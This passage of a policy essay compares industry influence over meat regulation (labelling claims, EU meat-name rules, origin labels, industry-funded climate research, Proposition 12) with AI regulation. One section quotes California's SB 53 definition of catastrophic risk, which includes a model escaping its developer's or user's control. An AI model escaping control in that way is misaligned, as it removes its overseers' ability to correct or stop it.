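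That objection comes from the Animal Welfare Institute, a non-profit that has used freedom of information requests to find out what companies send in. Its *Petition to Amend FSIS Labeling Regulations* (2014) reported that FSIS could find no records for 20 of 25 claims on 19 products. In 2023 the institute reviewed a larger set of 97 claims, mostly "humanely raised" and similar phrases. Its *Comments on FSIS Guideline on Substantiating Animal-Raising or Environment-Related Labeling Claims* (2024) gives the results. FSIS had no application on file for 48 of the claims. For another six, the company had applied without sending any relevant evidence, and for 28 the institute judged the evidence insufficient. Together these make up 82 of the 97 claims, or 85%. In *US Beefs Up Campaign to Ensure Accurate Animal Welfare Claims on Packaging* (2023), Dena Jones, who ran the institute's farm animal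 programme, told Claims Journal that the evidence was often "a sentence or two".

The institute campaigns for stricter labels and chose which files to request. It also relied on its own judgement in classing the evidence as insufficient in 28 cases. The other 54 cases, which make up 56% of the claims, do not depend on that judgement, because a file either contains relevant evidence or doesn't. Where a file is missing, FSIS may have lost it, or the company may never have applied, which would be illegal.

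The USDA Office of Inspector General reached a milder conclusion in *Controls Over Meat, Poultry, and Egg Product Labels* (2020), calling FSIS's controls "generally effective". Its auditors drew a random sample of 60 labels that had needed approval in 2018 and found nine with incomplete, inaccurate or unsupported applications. The audit offers little evidence about "humanely raised" in particular, because the sample included every kind of special claim, such as "gluten free", and six of the nine faulty applications lacked processing details that staff need to check handling instructions such as "keep frozen". But it helps explain how weak applications get through. FSIS had 18 permanent staff for about 14,000 labels a year, or roughly three per person per working day, and they had no written procedure or checklist for reviewing them.

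Auditors and campaigners both relied on paperwork, which can be complete and still be untrue. In 2023 FSIS and USDA's research service instead took liver and kidney samples from 189 cattle bound for the "raised without antibiotics" market, and FSIS found antibiotic residues in 37 of them, or 20%. The cattle came from 79 slaughterhouses, and 27 of those had at least one positive animal. The positive cattle had been given or exposed to drugs that their label would have ruled out, though this doesn't prove fraud, because a farm could mix up its animals or its feed. FSIS wrote to the slaughterhouses that they might have sold misbranded meat and recommended that they prevent it from happening again.

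### The 2024 guideline and PETA's petition

In August 2024 FSIS issued a new guideline on such claims. It "strongly encourages" companies to use independent certifiers, who can visit farms, and to test for antibiotics if they claim to use none. It also encourages companies that label meat "pasture-raised" to show that the animals spent most of their lives on land covered mainly by growing plants. The guideline is not legally binding.

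The Animal Welfare Institute had asked for binding rules. In 2019 FSIS rejected its 2014 petition for compulsory certification, on the grounds that many small plants could not afford it. In 2024 it also rejected the institute's 2016 petition for a detailed legal definition of "free range". FSIS argued that farming methods and consumers' expectations keep changing, so fixed definitions would go out of date and could penalise producers who improve. This is a fair objection to a rule that prescribes one way of keeping chickens, but a weaker one to a legal minimum, which producers could exceed. In the institute's own surveys between 2013 and 2021, at least 80% of consumers consistently said that "humanely raised" should mean better care than the industry's minimum standards.

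People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA), an animal rights group, wanted something quite different. In June 2022 it petitioned FSIS to stop approving claims about how animals live altogether, since an agency that cannot inspect farms cannot know whether they are true. FSIS (2024) refused on 28 August, for four main reasons:

- Congress requires the agency to approve meat labels before sale and to keep misleading ones off the market.
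- Checking a company's documents does not amount to regulating farms, and no company has to make these claims.
- If FSIS stopped reviewing the claims, companies could not make even truthful ones, which might violate their freedom of speech.
- The particular amendment PETA wanted would backfire. It would move the claims into the category of labels that companies may use without sending them to FSIS at all.

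These are good answers to PETA, and the last is decisive against the amendment as PETA wrote it. But they don't answer the Animal Welfare Institute, which wanted FSIS to keep approving claims but demand better evidence. A certificate requirement would still let companies make any claim they could support.

It is unclear whether this lenient system is a product of capture. The law states the public interest clearly enough, and at least one change went against it. Under the 2016 guideline, companies had to explain "free range" on the label, but FSIS dropped that requirement for poultry in 2019 with little explanation. The change alone does not show that poultry companies caused it. Congress never gave FSIS power over farms, and a small staff would struggle to check thousands of claims whatever the industry wanted.

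The industry is also divided. Perdue Farms, one of the largest American chicken companies, petitioned in 2023 for a stricter rule on "pasture-raised". It complained that companies could use the phrase for birds that only had access to the outdoors, and that these competed with birds that lived on pasture. FSIS adopted something close to Perdue's definition, but only encouraged companies to follow it.

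### Thirty-one words for meat

In December 2024 the European Commission proposed a law to strengthen farmers' position in negotiations with the companies that buy from them, covering matters such as written contracts. The European Parliament then added restrictions on the names of plant-based food, which went beyond the original proposal, according to a UK Government memorandum. Céline Imart, a French centre-right member and cereal farmer, sponsored the restrictions.

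On 8 October 2025 the Parliament approved the amended package by 532 votes to 78, with 25 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Strengthening of the position of farmers in the food supply chain* (2025). Members voted separately on the naming amendment and were much more divided, passing it by 355 to 247, according to The Cattle Site's *EU backs ban on 'veggie-burger' label* (2025). That version would have banned "veggie burger". Reports sometimes mistake the vote on the package for the vote on names.

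Regulation (EU) 2026/1739 reserves the word "meat" and 31 other terms for products that come from animals. Most of these terms name species, such as "chicken" and "beef", or cuts, such as "brisket" and "wing". The Commission may exempt names whose meaning is already clear from long use. The ban also covers meat grown from animal cells, although the EU has not yet authorised any for sale. National governments and the Parliament reached a compromise on 5 March 2026 that dropped a proposed ban on "burger" and "sausage" but added "steak" and "liver" to the list. The Parliament approved the final text in June by 560 votes to 75, according to The Brussels Times' *EU Parliament backs new rules to reshape food market, bolster farmers*.

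The rules apply from 19 August 2029, and companies may sell off old stock until 2032 at the latest. NOVA Consumer Lab's *The Naming of Meat Alternatives under EU Food Law* says that the name "plant-based steak" will be illegal, but "veggie burger" will not. It also says that someone may challenge the regulation in court.

### Are shoppers confused?

The usual argument for the law is that people buy plant-based food by mistake. The strongest experimental support comes from *What's in a name?* (Ketelings, Havermans and colleagues, 2025), in which participants sorted products as quickly as possible into animal-based and plant-based. They made significantly more mistakes when a plant-based product had a meat-like name, and took 116 milliseconds longer on average. In an earlier summary of their work with Dutch consumers, *The Potentially Misleading Effect of Meat Terminology on Plant-Based Meat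 Alternative Labels* (2024), the team cautioned that the effect appears when people see only the name. Packaging and a product's place in the supermarket can greatly reduce it.

The Australian government commissioned a larger experiment on whole labels after complaints from the meat and dairy industries. Food Standards Australia New Zealand (FSANZ) ran it in September 2024. In *Labelling of plant-based protein products and dairy alternatives* (2024), FSANZ reports that it randomly assigned 2,946 adults to 12 groups, each of which saw a different type of label on eight products. Some labels used words such as "beef", some showed a picture of an animal, and some put the words "plant-based" in smaller type or away from the product's name. Meat and dairy words did not affect how well people understood what a product contained, either alone or combined with another feature. The only combination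 that reduced accuracy was an animal picture with "plant-based" away from the product's name, and then only slightly and only for dairy substitutes.

The two experiments are compatible, because a meat word may slow people down by a tenth of a second without misleading anyone who has time to read the packet. The Australian participants spent about eight or nine seconds on each product, perhaps longer than a hurried shopper would, but shoppers can also use the ingredients list and the product's place on the shelf. The Australian trial is the better guide to whether a word should be banned from real packets.

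In a 2023 Opinium poll cited in FoodNavigator's *Consumers confused by ‘meaty’ names on plant-based meat* (2025), 20% of British consumers said labelling had at some point led them to confuse plant-based and meat products. But such a poll cannot show that the names caused the confusion. A research review summarised in FoodNavigator's *Consumers are confused by plant-based meat* (2025) included a study in which more than 30% of consumers were unsure whether plant-based meat products contained animal ingredients. The word "protein" confused nearly as many of them as meat words did.

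### The farmers' case

Copa-Cogeca, which represents European farmers and their cooperatives, supported an earlier French ban in its *Contribution as regards the TRIS Notification 2023/0510/FR (France)* (2023). It argued that even shoppers who recognise a substitute may assume it is as nutritious as meat, and cited a finding that half of French consumers believe plant-based drinks provide the same nutrients as milk. However, the EU already bars most of those drinks from being sold as milk, so the example suggests that reserving a name does little to correct the belief. In the Australian trial, people generally thought plant-based products differed somewhat in nutrition from animal products, and no feature of the label changed that.

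Copa-Cogeca also argues that sellers of substitutes take advantage of a reputation that livestock farmers built over decades. This argument is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on shoppers being confused. The EU already bars sparkling wine made outside Champagne from using that name, even if the label gives its true origin. Meat words seem to have commercial value, since the review that FoodNavigator summarised found that they often lead people to expect a meatier taste. But "steak" is an ordinary word that no farmer can take credit for, unlike "Champagne", which belongs to the producers of one region.

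Consumer groups mostly opposed the law. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, called the confusion argument "nonsense" in *EU confusingly bans some “meaty” names for plant-based foods* (2026). Its 2020 survey found that about 70% of consumers did not object to names such as "veggie burger", most of them provided the label was clear. DW's *Plant-based 'burger' label grilled in EU parliament* (2025) reports that German supermarkets and Burger King also objected, because unfamiliar names would make products harder to sell.

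The final list is hard to explain as consumer protection. Nobody has shown that "plant-based steak" misleads more people than "plant-based sausage", though one could argue that "chicken" names an animal while "burger" names a shape. Imart gave a simpler explanation in FarmingUK's *EU bans 'steak' and 'bacon' labels on vegan and vegetarian products*, where she welcomed the deal as protection against "a form of unfair competition". The butter producers in Stigler's example wanted the state to suppress margarine for much the same reason.

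Even so, the law is a doubtful case of capture. Farmers' organisations asked for it openly, elected politicians voted for it in a bill titled as a measure to help farmers, and their opponents saved the two most commercially important names. Carpenter and Moss would want to rule out ordinary representation before calling this capture. The law is still protectionist, and the evidence does not support the claim that it protects shoppers.

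### Ranchers against packers

Country-of-origin labels on meat have divided the American industry for two decades. Congress made them compulsory in 2008, mostly at the urging of northern ranchers who competed with Canadian cattle, according to PBS's *Congress may repeal meat labeling law*. Consumer advocates also supported them. The rules eventually required labels on cuts of meat to list where the animal was born, raised and slaughtered. McCadney and Kim (2015) explain in *Canada and Mexico to Seek Retaliatory Measures Following WTO’s Final Ruling* that packers could no longer mix American and foreign meat unless they labelled it as mixed.

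Keeping track of imported animals costs money, and a packer could avoid the cost by buying only American ones. Canada and Mexico complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) that this was discrimination, and in May 2015 they won for the fourth time. The WTO then allowed them to retaliate with tariffs on about $1 billion of trade a year. Congress repealed the labelling requirement for beef and pork that December. The pork producers' council had sent members of Congress a letter urging repeal, which 248 other organisations also signed, according to AASV's *Congress repeals COOL meat labeling provision* (2015).

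The packers got what they wanted, but the threat of tariffs would have given Congress a strong reason to act without any lobbying. Not all farmers sided with the ranchers, since pork producers stood to lose export sales in a trade war. In July 2026 R-CALF USA, which represents independent cattle producers, asked the Senate to restore compulsory labels for beef (Bullard, 2026). The National Cattlemen's Beef Association, which also claims to speak for ranchers, calls such labels "failed policy", according to Farm Action's *The Beef Lobby Doesn’t Want You to Know*.

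After the repeal, packers could sell beef from foreign-born cattle as "Product of USA" if they processed it in the United States. Consumers and a rancher sued Tyson and other packers, claiming these labels were misleading, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2022 that the plaintiffs could not use state law to challenge labels FSIS had approved. FSIS's approval had in effect protected the packers. In March 2024 FSIS changed the rule. Since January 2026, companies have been allowed to use the phrase only for meat from animals born, raised, slaughtered and processed in the United States. FSIS put this definition into binding regulations five months before it called the same approach impractical for claims about how animals live, though origin is easier to define than humane treatment.

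### Who checks a developer's safety claims?

AI developers also make claims that the public cannot verify, for example that a model poses a low risk of catastrophe. California's SB 53 at least defines catastrophic risk. The harm must reach a minimum scale in a single incident, and it must come about in one of three ways: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or it escapes the control of its developer or user. A chatbot that encouraged hundreds of people to harm themselves over several years would not qualify, because each death would be a separate incident. The EU's AI Act uses the wider term "systemic risk", which can include damage to public health, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

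SB 53 defines catastrophe but lets each developer decide, in its own framework, when a model has become dangerous enough to cause one, much as FSIS lets chicken companies write their own definition of "humanely raised".

A dispute in February 2026 showed how much can depend on the wording of a developer's safety framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cyberattack capabilities. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own over long periods.

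SB 53 also bans "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models or how the developer manages it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. But the ban exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances.

Meat law is stricter as written, since it has no such exemption and requires approval in advance. But one advantage of California's approach is that no official certifies a developer's claims, so a developer cannot defend itself with a certificate based on thin paperwork, the way the packers did with "Product of USA".

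Selective statements will be harder to police than false ones. The public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report was accurate about how much AI was speeding up research, but it left out how close the private estimate was to a factor of 2. A court might well find that version reasonable. False statements can also go unnoticed if officials see only what a company sends them. FSIS found antibiotics in one in five cattle because it took its own samples, but SB 53 gives California's officials no power to test a model themselves.

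## Does industry funding shape the research that regulators use?

In 2004 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched a $15 million study to find a reliable way to estimate air pollution from livestock farms, so that it could regulate it. Livestock trade associations paid for the study, and in exchange the EPA agreed not to take civil action against participating farms during the data collection, which was supposed to take two years. A delay would therefore protect the farms whatever the measurements showed. Nearly 14,000 farms joined, but researchers collected data at only about two dozen. As Lauber, Morris and colleagues (2025) recount in *The Animal Agriculture Industry’s Role in Obstructing Climate Action*, the EPA had still not published any final methods by April 2023, and the farms still had their immunity.

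Industry money usually reaches regulators indirectly, through university researchers. The most detailed account is *The animal agriculture industry, US universities, and the obstruction of climate understanding* (Morris and Jacquet, 2024), which traces the American livestock industry's response to *Livestock's Long Shadow*. In that 2006 report, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) attributed 18% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions to livestock. The paper draws on published material, such as press releases, archived websites, CVs and tax filings, and on documents released under public records laws.

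### Two scientists and their centres

Morris and Jacquet focus on Frank Mitloehner, an animal scientist at the University of California, Davis, and his former doctoral student Kimberly Stackhouse-Lawson, now a professor at Colorado State University. In 2009 the beef checkoff gave Mitloehner $26,000 to assess the FAO report. He and two co-authors then published *Clearing the Air*, which criticized the FAO for comparing emissions from every stage of meat production with only the direct emissions from transport. One of the FAO report's authors conceded the point. The paper did not dispute the FAO's evidence on livestock emissions.

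The paper mostly argued that livestock's share of emissions was much smaller in the United States than worldwide. This is true, but a low share may only mean that a country burns a lot of fossil fuel. For example, if two countries emit 100 million and 20 million tonnes a year in total, and each country's herd emits 4 million, livestock's share is 4% in the first and 20% in the second, even though the two herds warm the planet equally.

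The publicity went further than the paper. The university's press release, "Don't Blame Cows for Climate Change", quoted Mitloehner as saying that people could reduce emissions, "but not by consuming less meat and milk". Morris and Jacquet found neither that claim nor any research supporting it in the paper. Newspapers reported that Mitloehner had disproved the link between livestock and climate change, and mostly left out who had funded the paper. Mitloehner's name appeared in an average of six publications a year from 2004 to 2009, and in 59 in 2010.

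In 2018 Mitloehner became the founding director of the CLEAR Center at Davis, which researches and publicises the environmental effects of livestock. Its main donor is IFEEDER, the charitable arm of the American Feed Industry Association, which has given or committed $2.88 million. The pork checkoff gave $600,000, a state cattle council nearly $200,000 and Burger King $106,000. Greenpeace Unearthed's *Revealed* (2022) used more than 100 pages of correspondence to show that the founding agreement provided for an advisory board of 12 agribusiness funders. IFEEDER wrote that Mitloehner "provides a neutral, credible, third party voice" to reporters and at government meetings.

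Colorado State set up a similar centre, AgNext, in 2020 and hired Stackhouse-Lawson to run it. She had been chief sustainability officer at JBS USA, which donated $230,000. Morris and Jacquet put AgNext's funding at more than $4.4 million. Their itemised figures add up to about $1.8 million from industry, $0.9 million in industry funding that was still pending, and $1.8 million from government and other public sources.

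They also scored both scientists on 20 yes-or-no questions, such as whether they had received industry grants, testified to Congress on a subject that affected their funders, or failed to disclose funding. Mitloehner scored 19 and Stackhouse-Lawson 15. These scores are hard to interpret without a comparison group, because many animal science professors would presumably score several points for grants, awards and papers written with industry staff. Marion Nestle, who has long tracked food companies' funding of research, notes in *How the food industry exerts influence II* (2024) that the study focuses on two individuals, whereas she considers the problem systemic.

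The approach is older than the FAO report. *The animal agriculture industry's obstruction of campaigns promoting individual climate action* (Loy and Jacquet, 2025) shows that after environmentalists urged people in 1989 to eat less beef, the cattle industry paid a Texas A&M researcher to estimate its emissions. He concluded that cattle were "not a significant source of greenhouse gases". The person who led an EPA report on the subject called his estimate "rather low". In 1990 the cattlemen's association spent another $25,000 to have Texas A&M researchers check and rebut *Diet for a New America*, a book that promoted plant-based eating.

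Jacquet worked on all three of these academic studies and Morris on two, so the studies are not independent confirmation of one another. In their paper, both researchers also disclose interests of their own. Morris runs a programme on animals and the law at Yale, and Jacquet has received small sums from an animal rights institute.

### The experts in policy debates

Mitloehner's work figured in several decisions about meat and climate.

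| Year | What policymakers were deciding | Mitloehner's part | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2016 | Whether US dietary guidelines should recommend less meat on environmental grounds | Wrote a white paper that the feed association sent to USDA and the White House | The guidelines left the advice out |
| 2016 | Whether to stop the armed forces from adopting "Meatless Mondays" | The feed association gave the House of Representatives his white paper | The House voted for the ban, but the Senate bill did not include it |
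| 2019 | Whether to mention cows in a fact sheet on the Green New Deal, a proposed climate programme | Criticised the idea on Twitter, then spoke to the sponsor's staff | The sponsor's office removed the reference |
| 2019 | Whether California should help schools pay for plant-based meals | Discussed the bill at a cattle industry lobbying event | The bill passed the state Assembly by 63 to 12 and died in the Senate |
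| 2020–2021 | Which projects should earn credits in California's carbon market | Sat on the state's advisory task force as a scientist | The task force recommended rules for crediting feed additives that reduce methane, among other projects |

The evidence that he changed these outcomes is mixed. It is clearest for the Green New Deal, but the document involved was only a fact sheet. The feed association credited his white paper with keeping environmental advice out of the dietary guidelines, but trade associations like to show their members results, and the paper may have come too late to affect the decision. Loy and Jacquet cite it as a 2016 publication, and the government announced its decision in 2015, although an earlier version may have circulated. He had a formal role on the California task force, and his centre's main backers were feed companies, which sell the kind of additives recommended.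 But these additives can reduce methane, so the recommendation may have been sound.

Stackhouse-Lawson also testified to a House subcommittee in 2022. In her testimony, *Sustainability in the Livestock Sector*, she described AgNext as a leader in research on animal and ecosystem health "while enhancing profitability of the supply chain". According to Morris and Jacquet, she also told the members that measures to improve sustainability should not sacrifice profitability. That is a view about priorities, which a farm economist might defend, rather than a scientific finding.

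### A metric that suits large herds

The hardest case to judge is Mitloehner's support for GWP*, a way of comparing methane with carbon dioxide. The usual measure, GWP100, counts each tonne of methane as about 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide because of the warming it causes over 100 years. But methane lasts only about 12 years in the air. If a herd's emissions stay constant, new methane roughly replaces the old, and the temperature rises little further. Carbon dioxide keeps accumulating. GWP* therefore depends on how emissions have changed. In the version its developers published in 2019, the carbon dioxide equivalent is

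28 × (4*E* − 3.75*E*<sub>20</sub>),

where *E* is this year's methane and *E*<sub>20</sub> is the methane emitted 20 years earlier.

For example, a large herd that has emitted 100 tonnes of methane every year for decades would count as 2,800 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year under GWP100 and 700 under GWP*. If the herd's emissions fell to 90 tonnes over 20 years, its GWP* figure would be −420, as if the herd were cooling the planet. If a poor country had no cattle 20 years ago and has a small herd emitting 10 tonnes a year today, that herd would count as 280 tonnes under GWP100 but 1,120 under GWP*, more than the steady herd ten times its size.

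Mitloehner has used GWP* to argue that American beef and dairy could become "climate neutral" before 2050 without smaller herds. The climate scientist Carl Schleussner told Greenpeace Unearthed that this makes "historic warming disappear". Mitloehner replied that GWP* correctly represents methane's effect on temperature. Alison Van Eenennaam, his colleague at Davis, wrote on the BioBeef Blog that researchers at Oxford, not the livestock industry, developed the metric. She also wrote that it assigns higher emissions to growing herds than GWP100 does.

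Morris and Jacquet accept that GWP* predicts global temperature better than GWP100 does, but they object to using it for a single country or industry, where the result depends heavily on the starting date. GWP* is good for estimating how much more a herd will warm the planet, but it does not settle how much of the existing warming the herd's owners should undo, which matters more when a government decides who has to cut emissions.

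### The scientists' reply

In *Full disclosure*, a reply to press reports on CLEAR's funding, Mitloehner says that working with farmers is in his job description and asks, "Who else is supposed to fund research to mitigate emissions from animal agriculture?" He told Inside Climate News, for *The Livestock Industry’s Secret Weapons*, that private sources fund about 70% of university-based farm research and about half of his own. He also said that Morris and Jacquet had not challenged the validity of his 130 publications. Both universities defended their researchers, and Stackhouse-Lawson said that funders had no influence on AgNext's results.

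Industry money is normal in applied research, and a scientist who tests feed additives needs someone to supply them. The claim that the funding was disclosed is only partly right. The CLEAR Center, in *Dr. Frank Mitloehner guests on Agritalk Radio to Talk Funding*, stressed that the press had found no disclosure violations. The 2009 press release did name the beef checkoff, but the paper itself did not. In October 2020 the centre's website attributed its outside support to "philanthropy" without naming IFEEDER. Mitloehner's CV lists $4 million between 2012 and 2017 from the drug company Eli Lilly, which then owned Elanco Animal Health. Morris and Jacquet searched a large database and found no paper of his since 2012 that acknowledged either company.

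Van Eenennaam calls the criticism of Mitloehner an attack on the person instead of the argument. The complaint is fair against anyone who dismisses a study because of its funding. It is a weaker defence of the centre's communications, since the funders valued them largely because the speaker seemed independent.

Other defenders of livestock point to financial interests on the opposing side. *Meat matters* (2023), a review article, notes that Bill Gates and Richard Branson have invested in meat substitutes, and that the foundation Open Philanthropy has funded journalism critical of livestock farming in The Guardian and Sentient. It also argues that governments steer the research they pay for. Studies from both sides warrant the same scrutiny. But rival interests do not make either side's findings more reliable, and a regulator who settles on the midpoint between their claims will favour whichever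 side exaggerates more.

### Does the money change the findings?

A funder can influence research without changing anyone's results. Suppose ten scientists each publish one paper a year on livestock's share of emissions. Five honestly estimate 8% and the other five 12%, so the average estimate is 10%. An industry then funds the first five so that each can publish three papers a year. There are now 15 papers with an estimate of 8% and five with an estimate of 12%, and the average is 9%. Nobody has changed their mind or done poor work, but a regulator who reads the literature will get a lower estimate.

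There is good evidence that the livestock industry selects convenient researchers in this way. Mitloehner objected in 2005 when Californian officials used his measurements to regulate air pollution from dairies, because he thought the measurements were too imprecise. Morris and Jacquet suggest that this objection may have drawn the beef industry's attention four years later. But his CV records industry funding since 2002, so that funding may already have influenced his views by 2005.

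The industry can also organise scientists who already agree with it. In 2019 the EAT-Lancet Commission, an international group of researchers, recommended that people in rich countries eat far less meat. Mitloehner mobilised more than 40 scientists against its report. They received "zero funding", according to a CLEAR document that Loy and Jacquet quote. More than 1,000 scientists reportedly signed the Dublin Declaration of 2022, which defends livestock's role in society, and most of them probably believed what they signed. Lauber and colleagues report that agribusiness consultants coordinated the declaration and that the EU's agriculture commissioner endorsed it.

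There is less evidence that money changed findings. In the clearest case, Aarhus University in Denmark withdrew a 2019 report on beef and the climate after it emerged that the meat company Danish Crown and an industry association had helped write it. In California, a dairy research foundation paid a consulting firm to prepare a study that named Mitloehner and two colleagues as authors. The foundation had listed "maintain voluntary, incentive-based approaches" in advance as one of the project's benefits to the industry. The finished study called direct regulation of dairy emissions "misguided", though its authors may have reached that conclusion on the evidence.

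Comparing numbers is less conclusive because sources disagree on Mitloehner's estimate. Loy and Jacquet report that his white paper estimated that one meatless day a week would cut US emissions by 0.3%, compared with 0.7% to 1.4% in peer-reviewed studies. Morris and Jacquet give his figure as 0.6%, which would be just below that range.

Morris and Jacquet also cite reviews of research on drugs, sugary drinks and tanning beds that link industry funding to favourable results, but they did not test for the same effect in livestock science. Selection could explain even a strong correlation. Ruling it out would require comparing the same researchers' work before and after they received industry money, or assigning funding at random. This matters for policy because disclosure rules do little about selection when each paper is sound. Public grants for researchers whom the industry would not fund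 would do more, and would also be an answer to Mitloehner's question about who else should pay.

### What AI researchers need from developers

Researchers who study frontier AI depend on industry for access to models as well as for grants. An animal scientist can buy cattle and measure their methane without asking JBS, but no outside researcher can study an unreleased model without the developer's consent. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research that describes AI companies concentrating control over data and computing power, funding academic work and sponsoring academic events.

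Tran and colleagues used AI companies' products even to study possible industry influence on AI rules, which shows how ordinary such dependence has become. They used Google's Gemini to extract citations from thousands of pages and Anthropic's Claude to classify sources that simpler methods could not identify. They checked a sample of 623 classifications by hand and found that 620 were right. There is no sign that the tools biased the study, but few university groups could build their own.

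AI developers can select researchers by controlling access to their models, much as livestock companies do by awarding grants. A developer can decide which outsiders see a model, for how long and what they may publish, as the terms for embedded evaluators show. Researchers can avoid these controls by studying models whose weights are public, but the results may not apply to a developer's strongest system. Job prospects also tie researchers to industry. Three of Mitloehner's former students later led sustainability work at the National Cattlemen's Beef Association, and a doctoral student in AI who criticises a developer may likewise be criticising a future employer. None of this proves that AI researchers are suppressing findings, and METR's criticism of Anthropic suggests that some are not.

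### The evidence in public comments

Companies could use public comment periods on proposed rules to overwhelm officials with technical material that nobody else can check. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls the advantage this gives them "information capture".

Tran and colleagues tested whether this was happening in AI policy. They collected comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information from ten federal agencies. After removing very short submissions, duplicates and supplementary attachments, they had 2,664 comments to analyse. They then counted the sources each commenter cited, adjusting for comment length.

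Businesses cited fewer sources than any other kind of organisation. Universities cited 2.4 times as many, civil society groups 2.3 times, government bodies 2.2 times and trade associations 1.7 times. The gap was largest for research articles, which universities cited roughly eight times as often as businesses did. Businesses mostly cited websites. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did, so businesses may leave the legal argument to the associations that represent them.

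Businesses were not unusual in citing their own work. Over half of all commenters did so at least once, and 38 organisations, including universities and civil society groups, made 55% of these self-citations. About 42% of citations to research articles were to preprints, papers that had not yet been peer reviewed, and this share did not differ reliably between types of commenter.

Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone produce information capture. Their data support this, with some limits. "Business" covers every kind of company, so the result may not hold for frontier AI developers. The study also leaves out figures that a company supplies without a citation or puts in an attachment. It does not record who paid for the research, so if a university cites a paper that a developer funded, the citation counts as academic evidence, even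 though this is the route that livestock companies used. Companies can also reach officials in other ways, including lobbying and congressional testimony.

### Developers that publish their own dangers

The meat and AI industries differ mainly in what they say about the harm their products could cause. Meat companies paid academics to dispute or minimise it, while several AI developers publish evidence that their own models could be dangerous, as in Anthropic's risk reports and OpenAI's worst-case experiment with gpt-oss.

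AI developers have more reasons than meat companies to publish evidence that their products are dangerous. Many of their employees worry about the risks, and California now requires large developers to summarise their risk assessments. Unlike evidence of beef's high methane emissions, evidence that a model is dangerous can also help sell it. A model that could help an attacker break into a bank's computers could presumably help the bank defend them.

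What developers leave out matters as much as what they publish. They withhold details that would help competitors, which can be the ones outsiders most need, as with Anthropic's redactions from METR's assessment. They also choose which dangers to study, so a company can report candidly on whether its model helps people make weapons while saying little about the model's effects on workers or the company's use of copyrighted books. If a developer runs ten tests and describes seven, readers generally cannot tell that it ran the other three.

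Researchers can also admit a danger and still dispute the remedy. Morris and Jacquet found no evidence that either Mitloehner or Stackhouse-Lawson had denied climate change or minimised its importance. This was the only one of the 20 questions on which Mitloehner did not score. Both accept that livestock emissions should fall, but they favour feed additives and voluntary measures over regulation or smaller herds. AI developers could similarly accept that their models are dangerous and steer governments towards remedies that the companies control. Yew and Judge, whom Tran and colleagues cite, argue that technical claims about AI safety have already been used to redirect oversight towards voluntary standards.

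AI companies have also called for "evidence-based policymaking", which Tran and colleagues consider a potential delaying tactic because businesses cite so little evidence in their own comments. The demand is reasonable in itself, since a rule based on a mistaken idea of the risk could do harm. But developers hold much of the evidence, so if regulators have to wait for it, developers can influence how long they wait. Farms joined the EPA's air pollution study on the understanding that it would take two years.

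## How do the two industries fight state safety laws?

States can regulate where Congress has not, and California has done so for both pigs and frontier AI. No federal law sets how much space a farmer must give a pig, and Congress has passed no binding safety rules for frontier AI models. The pork industry and much of the AI industry have asked the federal government for preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Congress has not yet granted it to either industry. AI companies have had more success softening state bills before they became law.

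### Proposition 12 in the Supreme Court

In November 2018, more than 7.5 million Californians, 63% of those voting, approved the ballot measure Proposition 12, according to Humane World for Animals' *In win for animals, the Save Our Bacon Act is excluded*. It bans the sale in California of pork, veal and eggs from animals in cruel confinement, wherever the farm is. The campaign page *Remove Section 12006 and Rep. Gosar's Amendment # 16 from Farm Bill* quotes the legal definition, which covers any confinement that prevents an animal from "lying down, standing up, fully extending its limbs, or turning around freely".

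The measure also requires at least 24 square feet for each breeding sow whose offspring are sold as chops or bacon in California. The usual gestation crate, a metal stall for a pregnant sow, provides about 14. Californians eat roughly 13% of the country's pork, but the state produces hardly any, so farmers in states like Iowa and North Carolina would have to do most of the rebuilding. The National Pork Producers Council estimated that compliance would add about $13, or 9.2%, to the cost of producing a pig.

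The council and the American Farm Bureau Federation sued in 2019, relying on the constitutional clause that lets Congress regulate trade between states. Courts have long held that this clause also limits the states, even when Congress has not acted, mainly by stopping them from favouring their own businesses. The groups conceded that Proposition 12 treated Californian and outside farms alike, so they made two other arguments.

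In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), pork producers argued that a state may not pass a law whose practical effect is to control business in other states. All nine justices rejected this as a general rule. Many state laws have such effects, since manufacturers often redesign a product for the whole country to satisfy one large state.

The producers also relied on a 1970 precedent, *Pike v. Bruce Church*, under which a court can strike down an even-handed law if its burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds its local benefits. They lost this argument 5–4, and the majority did not agree on why. Justice Neil Gorsuch and two others thought judges had no way to weigh farmers' costs against voters' moral objections to cruelty. Four justices, including Gorsuch, thought the producers had not plausibly alleged a substantial burden. The four dissenters would have sent the case back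 for a lower court to weigh the burden against the benefits. Six justices still thought courts could sometimes strike down a law on this ground, so other industries can still try the argument.

Gorsuch added that the producers could take their complaint to Congress, but that Congress had so far declined their requests.

### From the EATS Act to Save Our Bacon

Those requests were already a decade old. Steve King, an Iowa Republican, twice got the House to add an override of state farming standards to a farm bill, the package of farm and food-aid law that Congress is supposed to renew every five years. Negotiators dropped the override both times, in 2014 and 2018.

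After *Ross*, Republicans reintroduced the Ending Agricultural Trade Suppression (EATS) Act. It would have stopped a state from imposing its own production standards on almost any farm product from another state. Harvard's Animal Law and Policy Program counted more than 1,000 state and local laws it might threaten, including rules against plant pests and livestock disease. Because the bill was so broad, it also drew opposition from people with no interest in pig farming.

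In 2025, Representative Ashley Hinson of Iowa introduced a narrower bill, the Save Our Bacon Act, which covers only livestock. A state could still regulate farms within its borders, but could not make the sale of meat depend on how farmers elsewhere housed their animals. The chairman of the House Agriculture Committee put nearly identical language into Section 12006 of the 2026 farm bill, which the House passed on 30 April.

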